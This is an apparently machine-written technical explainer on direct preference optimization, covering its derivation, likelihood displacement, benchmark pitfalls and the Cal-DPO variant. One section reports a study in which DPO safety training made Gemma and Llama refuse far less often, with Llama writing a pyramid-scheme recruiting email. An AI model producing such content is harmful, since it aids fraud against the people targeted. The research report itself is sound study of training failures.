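# Calibrated and group-contrastive variants of direct preference optimization

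## How direct preference optimization works

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged better. Training widens the gap in probability between the better and the worse response, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard method for turning a raw language model into a helpful assistant.

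RLHF has three stages. First, developers train the language model on good example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Next, they collect comparisons between responses and train a separate network, the reward model, to score responses to match those comparisons. Finally, the language model generates responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts it toward the ones with high scores. DPO keeps the supervised stage but then trains the language model directly on the stored comparisons with a single loss, so it needs no reward model and generates no text during training. In a summarization test by Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

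DPO took a few months to catch on. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert says people needed until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that worked. One early success was Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters that was trained with DPO in a few hours (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, *Zephyr*, 2023). It outscored Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which is ten times larger, on a common conversation test. DPO is still in use. Lambert lists Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from late 2025, as models whose training included DPO or a close relative. He thinks it leads to a solid model rather than the best one, and that most large labs have the engineers to do something stronger.

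Many researchers have since modified the loss. Calibrated variants set a target for each response's reward, or for the gap between two rewards. Group-contrastive variants compare several responses to a prompt at once. Both address properties of the original loss that are easiest to see in its derivation.

### From comparisons to rewards

The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the model being trained, and the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of it. Each prompt $x$ has two responses: the chosen response $y_w$, which was preferred, and the rejected response $y_l$.

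DPO inherits from RLHF an assumption about where preferences come from, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Every response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that one response beats another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Here it turns the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability that the first response is preferred. That probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the first reward is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because the difference stays the same.

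RLHF then looks for the policy that earns the most reward without straying too far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term subtracts a penalty of β for each nat of Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses that the policy itself produces, and a nat is its unit when the logarithm is natural. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only near the text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

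This problem has an exact solution, and it takes only a little algebra to find. Write the KL term as an average, divide everything by −β, and the task becomes to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

This would itself be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because its values do not add up to 1. Dividing the denominator by its own sum over all responses, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and adds only a term $-\log Z(x)$ that the policy cannot influence. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore the repaired denominator:

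$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The formula multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. This factor is very sensitive to β. If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's increases by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1, and by a factor of about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

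### Cancelling the normalizer

The formula is useless as it stands. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could possibly write, so nobody can compute it. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the response. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term appears twice with opposite signs and drops out. What remains is the probability of a preference in terms of two language models, with no reward model anywhere. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ and maximizing the likelihood of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss:

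$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The implicit reward of a response, $\hat r$, is β times the log-ratio. The margin is the difference inside the sigmoid, the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. (*Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced one of the main calibrated variants, uses "implicit reward" for the log-ratio without β.) Computing the loss for a pair takes four log-probabilities, one for each response under each of the two models. The reference model is frozen, so its two log-probabilities never change, and Lambert notes that storing them in advance cuts peak memory by about half.

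### What a training step does

The gradient shows how the loss moves the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The bracket on the right gives the direction of the update, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that measures how wrong the current ordering is. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every pair has weight 0.5. A pair with a margin of 2 in the right direction has weight 0.12, and a pair with a margin of 2 in the wrong direction has weight 0.88, so the pairs that the policy still gets wrong count more in the update. Rafailov and colleagues found that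 a version without the weight could make the model's text degenerate.

The constant β appears both in front of the gradient and inside the sigmoid. A margin of 2 requires a log-ratio margin (the same difference without β) of 20 nats at β = 0.1, but only 4 nats at β = 0.5. With a larger β, the model therefore needs to move less from the reference model to reach the same loss, which is consistent with β's origin as a penalty on that movement. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, and Tunstall and colleagues used 0.1 for Zephyr.

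DPO and RLHF share the same mathematics, but in RLHF, PPO applies the KL penalty to responses that the policy has just generated. DPO has no separate penalty term, so β acts only through the responses in the dataset.

### Only the difference counts

Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has moved so that the chosen response has a log-ratio of +1 and the rejected response a log-ratio of −1. The margin is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the loss is −log σ(0.2), about 0.598. Any other two log-ratios that are 2 nats apart give the same loss:

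| Log-ratio of chosen response | Log-ratio of rejected response | Margin | Loss | Probability of chosen response, compared with the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +11 | +9 | 0.2 | 0.598 | about 59,900 times higher |
| +1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 2.7 times higher |
| −9 | −11 | 0.2 | 0.598 | about 8,100 times lower |

In the bottom row, the policy has almost stopped producing the preferred answer, yet the loss is the same as in the other two rows. The gradient weight is also the same in every row (0.45), so training does not correct the drop. Xiao and colleagues point out that subtracting the same constant from both scores leaves a ranking loss unchanged, so the loss does not depend on the scores' absolute size.

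In theory this should do no harm. Rafailov and colleagues prove that reward functions which differ only by a prompt-dependent constant lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy. They also prove that exactly one of these functions can be written as β times a log-ratio, because probabilities must sum to 1. If the log-probability of every possible response fell by 10 nats, the total probability would be far below 1.

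But the dataset usually contains only two of the possible responses to each prompt, and both can lose 10 nats of log-probability if other responses gain the lost probability. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) demonstrates this for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that aims for a margin of fixed size. Its example is a prompt with three possible responses, two of which are in the data. The loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but not their level, so both can be tiny while the unrated response has the rest. The KL divergence from the reference model then has no upper limit. The same argument applies to DPO, because its loss also depends only on the ratio. In real training runs, the probability of chosen responses often falls while the margin grows, which researchers call likelihood displacement.

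### No margin is large enough

For a single pair with margin $m$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. It is 0.693 at a margin of 0, 0.313 at 1, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. The loss has no minimum, so a wider margin always lowers it, if only slightly.

The optimal margin is finite when the labels for a pair disagree. If 80% of annotators prefer one response and 20% prefer the other, the loss on the minority labels grows with the margin, and the average loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. At β = 0.1, this is a log-ratio margin of roughly 14 nats. However, preference datasets for language models typically record only one label per pair, which has the same effect on the loss as unanimous agreement.

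*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, shows that if one response always beats another, its reward under the Bradley-Terry model must be infinitely higher. The optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, so the penalty meant to keep the policy near the reference model stops working when the labels are most one-sided. Small samples make this worse because the labels can be unanimous even when the true preference is not. If the true preference is 80%, three independent annotators will all choose the favorite about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

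Ordinary RLHF has the same infinite target, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it may suffer less because reward models underfit in practice. The reward models' scores stay finite, partly because developers regularize them, and this keeps the final policy closer to the reference model. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

How much this matters depends on how long one trains. The weight on a pair shrinks as its margin grows (below 0.01 at a margin of 5), and DPO runs are usually short. Tunstall and colleagues trained for one to three passes over the data at a very low learning rate. Still, the training schedule, rather than the objective, limits the margin in such runs, which is why several later losses set a target for it.

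### The data, and what a pair leaves out

Much of the research on DPO variants uses one dataset, UltraFeedback. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and randomly chose four models to answer each one. The pool of 17 models ranged from GPT-4 and Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 then scored each of the 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, rating the four responses to a prompt together to keep the scores consistent. So in most of these experiments, GPT-4 supplies the preferences that the theory attributes to humans.

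The loss takes two responses, so Tunstall and colleagues reduced each set of four scored responses to a pair. They used the response with the highest mean score as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Choosing at random, instead of always taking the worst response, gave more variety and a harder task, which they wanted. This "binarized" version became a standard training set and is still in use. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses its 61,100 pairs for training and another 2,000 for testing.

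The reduction keeps only one of the six possible comparisons among four responses, and it discards the scores. If the mean scores for a prompt were 4.8, 4.6, 3.0 and 1.5, the rejected response could be the near-equal 4.6 or the poor 1.5, and the DPO loss would treat the two pairs identically. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, object to this waste. They add that rating is a more efficient way to gather information than comparing, since K responses need K ratings but K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons.

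The derivation of DPO also works for more than two responses. Rafailov and colleagues give a version for complete rankings, based on the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options, and $Z(x)$ cancels there as well. Chen and colleagues start with a loss that classifies among any number of candidates and get DPO as the two-response case. The group losses rest mainly on the assumption that the extra responses improve the trained model, which has to be tested by experiment.

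UltraFeedback also departs from the theory because other models generated its responses, which makes it off-policy data. On-policy responses are sampled from the model being trained. The DPO recipe of Rafailov and colleagues begins by sampling both responses from the reference model, so the policy at least starts from the distribution that produced them. They expected people to reuse public datasets anyway, and suggested a partial remedy for cases where the model that generated the data is unavailable. The reference model is first fine-tuned on the chosen responses, which raises the probability it assigns to them.

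Opinions differ on how much the source of the responses matters. Lambert reports that including some responses from the model in training helps, because the comparison then applies to wording the model would use. He also describes later work on "delta learning", which found that the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses matters more than which models wrote them. The developers of Olmo 3 relied on that finding. One such pairing, for example, contrasts answers from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters with answers from one with 0.6 billion, and uses no on-policy data. This makes loss functions harder to compare, because two papers that both report a gain over DPO may have used quite different kinds of data.

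### The tests

Four benchmarks recur in this literature, and three of them use a strong language model as the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives some support for this practice. It found that strong models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other.

MT-Bench is the oldest of the three. It has 160 questions in eight areas, arranged in pairs of an opening question and a fixed follow-up. GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10.

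AlpacaEval 2 measures a model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo also serving as the judge. The first version used a much weaker baseline, text-davinci-003, so Zephyr's 90.6% there can't be used to predict its score on the second. A serious flaw of raw win rates is that they depend heavily on how detailed the answers are. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers with those it gave when prompted to be concise or detailed. Its win rate was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one.

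To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how the model would have done if its answers were as long as the baseline's. In the same experiment, this score rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction reduces the length bias but doesn't remove it, and a raw win rate reported alone is suspect.

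Arena-Hard is a deliberately difficult benchmark of 500 prompts, many of them technical. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected them from 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models. A judge model compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4 twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time.

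Li and colleagues also measured how well the benchmarks separate models, using the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs, length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 separated 83.2%, and MT-Bench only 22.6%. Those figures come from 20 leading models of early 2024, which differed from one another far more than two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with slightly different losses. A lead of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench is therefore very weak evidence for a new method.

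GSM8K needs no judge because each problem has a definite answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, assembled about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems, of which roughly 1,000 form the test set. The benchmark is no longer very informative about strong models, and *TinyGSM* (2023) was already aiming to get small models above 80%. It is useful here for checking whether preference training has made a model's arithmetic worse, which can happen even as its answers become more pleasing to a judge. Xiao and colleagues attribute such losses to the falling probability of chosen responses.

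## Why the preferred response can lose probability

Likelihood displacement is common in DPO training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that describe it. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) coined the term and defined it as a drop during training in both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses, measured over the whole training set. The loss permits this because it depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. But that doesn't explain why the chosen responses lose probability, since every update pushes the chosen response up with the same weight as it pushes the rejected one down.

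DPO can lower the chosen response's probability because a language model computes all its responses with the same weights. This would not happen if each response had its own parameter. Suppose a model picks among complete responses, each with a separately adjustable score, and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. A DPO step raises the chosen response's score, lowers the rejected response's score by the same amount and leaves the rest alone. The chosen response's log-probability then changes in proportion to $1 - p_w + p_l$, where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the current probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. This quantity is always positive, so the chosen response's probability rises.

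### Overlapping gradients

Write $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. For a small DPO step on one pair,

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \propto \|s_w\|^2 - \langle s_w, s_l\rangle, \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) \propto \langle s_w, s_l\rangle - \|s_l\|^2.$$

In the first expression, $\|s_w\|^2$ is the effect of pushing up the chosen response, and the inner product is the side effect of pushing down the rejected one. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) generalize this to losses that weight the two pushes differently, and find the inner product is usually positive in practice. Suppose the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. The inner product is 1.2, so the log-probability of the chosen response changes by 1 −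 1.2 = −0.2 and that of the rejected one by 1.2 − 4 = −2.8. Both fall, but the loss still decreases because the margin grows by 2.6.

*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) argues that the imbalance worsens as training goes on. As the rejected response becomes rarer, the loss becomes much more sensitive to its probability than to that of the chosen response, and the two usually share many tokens. This can only be part of the explanation, because the loss remains equally sensitive to the two log-probabilities. The timing fits at least one case, the vision-language training tracked in *ACPO* (2026), where the chosen response's implicit reward rose briefly under DPO and then declined steadily.

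### Which pairs cause it

Pal and colleagues gave an early explanation in *Smaug* (2024), attributing the drop to pairs that differ in only a few tokens. Suppose two worked solutions to an arithmetic problem differ in one digit. The tokens before that digit have the same probability in both responses, so they cancel out of the margin. The tokens after it are also the same, but training raises their probability after the correct digit and lowers it after the wrong one. Because the two contexts are almost identical, these effects nearly cancel. If the later tokens were less probable after the wrong digit, their gradients there tend to be larger, and the net effect is to lower their probability. A long preferred solution can lose more on these tokens than it gains at the digit. Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, penalizes the policy when the chosen response becomes less probable than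 under the reference model.

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even with short responses and few examples. They fine-tuned three small models to answer whether they agreed with a statement, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The chosen token's probability dropped by at least 0.21 at some point in training for every model and pair they report. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03. This was mostly harmless, because the probability moved to "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average within five steps. This reversal was brief, and other spellings of "no" had taken over by step 25.

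Their explanation depends on how a model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a hidden vector, each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, and a token's score is the dot product of the two. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Tokens whose vectors point along this difference gain the most, and the chosen token may not be among them. The table shows an invented example with two-dimensional vectors, in which the first coordinate represents negation. For simplicity, only the hidden vector moves, and it moves by exactly this difference.

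| Token | Vector | Starting probability | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | 85% | −1 | −1.8 |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 0) | 5% | −3 | −3.8 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | 10% | +3 | +2.2 |

"Never" is more strongly negative than "No", so subtracting its vector from that of "No" gives (−1, 1), which points away from negation. The step widens the margin between "No" and "Never" by 2, as intended, but it raises the probability of "Yes" rather than "No".

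For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of how similar the pair looks to the model, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected response. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This score has the same form as the gradient condition above, with the sign reversed, and takes only one forward pass to compute. A high score predicts that the chosen response will lose probability. In a test of this prediction, pairs from UltraFeedback were ranked by score, and five groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking were used for separate training runs. The order of the groups by score exactly matched their order by loss of probability, with chosen responses losing the most in the highest-scoring group and gaining probability in the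 lowest-scoring one.

Pal and colleagues' criterion, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the fall in probability in the same test. This doesn't refute their account, which concerns near-identical solutions. Such pairs are probably rare in UltraFeedback because different models wrote its responses. The CHES score is also flawed, because it partly measures length. Almost all the inner products between hidden vectors are positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B), so the score is higher when the rejected response is longer.

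Updates on other training pairs may also lower the preferred response's probability. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and of others similar in meaning. With larger datasets, this spillover between related responses complicated the updates, and the paper suggests it as one cause of displacement.

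### Where the probability goes

Lowering the probability of an already improbable response can also lower the probability of other responses, including the preferred one. In a softmax, a step that lowers one token's log-probability raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. A token at 70% therefore gets ten times the boost of a token at 7%, so the most likely token gains probability and the others can lose it. With one-token answers, raising the chosen token's score offsets this effect. In long responses, the increases and decreases apply at different points in the text, so the offset is incomplete. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. In its experiments, DPO steadily raised the probability of the model's own most likely response, while the other measured responses, including the chosen ones, lost probability.

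There is also a more general argument that does not depend on the network's internals. Averaged over responses drawn from the reference model, the log-ratio equals minus a KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) \le 0.$$

Any change to the policy therefore makes the reference model's typical responses less probable on average. These are roughly the chosen responses if developers first fine-tuned the reference model on them. According to *MaPPO* (2025), Rafailov and colleagues concluded from this in a later paper that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of chosen responses, but chosen responses gained probability in Razin and colleagues' low-similarity group. The initial fine-tuning also isn't the whole cause, because even without it, the probability of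 "Yes" in Llama-3-8B dropped from 0.94 to 0.10.

Asadi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *C2-DPO*, found another way the preferred response can lose probability. The DPO loss also follows from an optimization problem in which the KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, instead of everything the model could write. They prove that the preferred and rejected responses both tend to lose probability under that problem's optimal policy. If DPO is in effect solving this problem, even a perfect optimizer could produce displacement.

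### A model that stopped refusing

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. Their main example of catastrophic displacement comes from safety training, in which they tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more.

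The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, which contains 450 unsafe requests. After 15 were removed, 85% of the rest, or about 370, were used for training. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and a small reward model broke ties. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. In one such pair, the prompt asks for an email promoting a pyramid scheme. One response says "I cannot write an email encouraging women to join a pyramid scheme" and the other says "I can't help you with a pyramid scheme". Both then offer other help in the same words.

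After one pass of DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. Llama now wrote the pyramid-scheme email. The rejected response was usually a refusal that the model itself had produced, so lowering its probability likely made the model refuse less in general.

This was a harsh test because the learning rate was the highest at which training stayed stable, fifty times the one in their other experiments. The training used no data on helpfulness, so the drop can't come from the usual trade-off in which a model becomes more helpful but less safe.

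They then tried three remedies: adding an NLL term, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and using a new dataset that paired refusals with non-refusals, written by other models and labeled by people.

| Training | Change in log-probability of chosen responses, Gemma (nats) | Same, Llama (nats) | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
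| DPO with NLL term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the NLL term |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

In the filtered runs, refusals increased even though the chosen responses still lost a great deal of probability. The increase was larger than with an NLL term whose weight Razin and colleagues had tuned for the highest refusal rate. The filter tended to keep pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, so the lost probability apparently went to other refusals. The drawback is that the filter left fewer than 20 training pairs. Keeping up to 15% of the data also worked, but the refusal rate dropped again when more was kept.

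### When the fall does harm

The probability of the exact text matters little for a long chat answer. A 300-token response with an average log-probability of −0.7 per token has a total of −210 nats, so the model will almost never write it word for word. A further 50-nat drop makes no practical difference unless equally good answers also become rarer. By contrast, refusals are short and formulaic, so a few wordings can account for much of the probability, and a large drop in their probability changes what users see.

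Evidence from chat supports this. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained the 7 and 35 billion parameter versions of Cohere's Command R with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six settings for each method. A reward model compared their answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models. Models with middling chosen likelihood did best, and for both model sizes a curve with one bend fitted the relationship about 25% better than a straight line. Shi and colleagues suggest that a slightly lower likelihood makes the output more varied, which helps on new prompts, until the model gives too much probability to irrelevant tokens. On two sets of trivia and search questions that test factual recall, however, models with higher chosen likelihood scored better.

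These are correlations across training runs, and the settings that changed the likelihood changed other things too. *AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a direct test. It started from SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over the response length, and added a parameter α that changes the shape of the reward. Displacement was strongest when α was near 0, which is ordinary SimPO, and weaker toward −2 and 2. Less displacement did not always mean better performance, since the length-controlled win rate peaked at a slightly positive α and dropped on both sides. With a tuned α, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 45.4%, compared with 42.1% for SimPO. However, α also changes the size of the gradients, so weak learning may explain the poor results at the extremes.

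In mathematics there is less room for a benign shift. Many different derivations can be correct, but usually only one final answer is, so probability that leaves a correct solution can easily end up on a wrong one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. Their own loss, BPO, works on whichever response's implicit reward is lagging. They report average accuracy on five competition-level benchmarks:

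| Model | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 35.0% | 23.3% | 13.2% |
| DPO | 41.0% | 6.7% | 39.3% |
| Cal-DPO | 43.6% | 20.0% | 24.3% |
| DPO-Positive | 44.9% | 23.3% | 30.9% |
| BPO | 46.7% | 30.0% | 31.2% |

All three losses designed to protect the chosen response beat DPO on average. The abstract reports a gain of 11.7 points "over DPO", but that is the gain over the untrained model, and the gain over DPO is 5.7. DPO still improved the model by 6 points overall, and it beat all three of these losses on Minerva Math. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, DPO reduced the number of correct answers from seven to two. IPO, which sets a target for the margin but none for the chosen response, reached 43.1%, almost the same as Cal-DPO. The results favor protecting the chosen response in mathematics, but they don't show that this protection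 caused the gains.

Chen, Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a broader set of tasks. They rescaled the two pushes during training so that the chosen response would hold its probability while the rejected one fell. This seems to help failed runs more than successful ones. For DPO on Mistral-7B, it raised the average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4, but the original run had largely failed, scoring 22.7 on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, which is about what guessing would give. That run still scored 37.6 on GSM8K, and rescaling raised this only to 38.2. For DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, which had not failed, the average rose by 0.5 points, and for SimPO on Mistral-7B by 0.01.

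### What a remedy has to do

Giving the chosen response more weight can keep it from losing probability, but because the gradients overlap, it can also make the rejected response more likely. In the numerical example above, giving the chosen response four times the weight of the rejected one would raise its log-probability by 2.8 and the rejected response's by 0.8. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) warns of this for safety training, where the rejected response may be the unsafe one. Chen, Wu and colleagues work out the range of weights that keeps the chosen response from losing probability and the rejected one from gaining it.

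Adding an NLL term to DPO can also make answers worse. Shi and colleagues tested the term at several strengths. Quality changed little when the term barely affected the likelihood of the chosen responses, and when the effect was larger, raising the likelihood too far could reduce quality. The term rewards the exact wording of the chosen response, and a model can become more likely to produce that wording without learning what makes the response good. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that better chosen responses improved results on every benchmark, whereas changing the quality of the rejected ones had no consistent effect. Models evidently learn a good deal from chosen responses, even though DPO often lowers the probability of those responses.

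A good remedy would therefore ensure that any probability leaving the chosen response goes to others of equal quality. A larger fall is tolerable in open-ended chat than in short refusals, factual answers or mathematics. However, a preference dataset contains only a few responses to each prompt, so the loss function can't measure where the rest of the probability went. It can control the chosen response's implicit reward, but this is at best a rough proxy for whether the probability stayed on good responses.

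## Cal-DPO: a target reward for each response

Calibrated direct preference optimization (Cal-DPO) controls the implicit reward of each response, whereas DPO controls only the difference between the rewards of two responses. Xiao and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2024. The method keeps a version of the DPO loss and adds two squared-error terms, which push the probability of the chosen response above its starting value and that of the rejected response below its own. The change adds one line of code but no new constant, because β also sets the targets.

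Write $a$ for the log-ratio of the chosen response and $b$ for that of the rejected one. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}} = -\log\sigma(a-b) + \Big(a-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(b+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The first term is the logistic DPO loss without β. The squared terms come from Xiao and colleagues' definition of calibrated implicit rewards, which requires the log-ratio of every response in the data to equal its true reward divided by β. Numerical rewards could be used where a dataset has them, but most datasets record only which response won. In that case, Cal-DPO assigns a reward of 1/2 to every chosen response and −1/2 to every rejected one, so the targets are 1/(2β) and −1/(2β).

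If β is 0.1, the targets are +5 and −5 nats, which would make the chosen response about 148 times more probable than under the reference model and the rejected one 148 times less probable. Both log-ratios start at 0, so the logistic term contributes 0.693 and each square contributes 25, for a loss of about 50.7. At that point, each square pushes its log-ratio toward the target with a gradient of magnitude 10, and the logistic term adds only 0.5. The whole loss is lowest at log-ratios of ±5.00002, practically the same as with the squares alone.

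At β = 0.1 or below, Cal-DPO is mostly a regression onto two fixed numbers, and the DPO term has only a small effect. Asadi and colleagues mention a loss by Wu and colleagues that is Cal-DPO without the DPO term. Xiao and colleagues don't report a run with only the squared terms, so their experiments can't show whether the DPO term contributes anything.

### What the squares add

A little algebra separates what is new in the squares from what other losses already do:

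$$\Big(a-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(b+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 = \tfrac12\Big(a-b-\frac1\beta\Big)^2 + \tfrac12\,(a+b)^2.$$

The part with $a-b$ depends only on the log-ratio margin and is smallest when that margin equals $1/\beta$. It is the IPO loss with half the weight and, for the same $\beta$, twice the target. Like the DPO loss, this part doesn't change when both log-ratios shift by the same amount. The part with $a+b$ does change, and is smallest when the two log-ratios are equal and opposite.

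The effect is easy to see in the three earlier cases that DPO can't tell apart, again with β = 0.1:

| Log-ratio of chosen response | Log-ratio of rejected response | DPO loss | Part with a − b | Part with a + b | Cal-DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +11 | +9 | 0.598 | 32 | 200 | 232.1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.598 | 32 | 0 | 32.1 |
| −9 | −11 | 0.598 | 32 | 200 | 232.1 |

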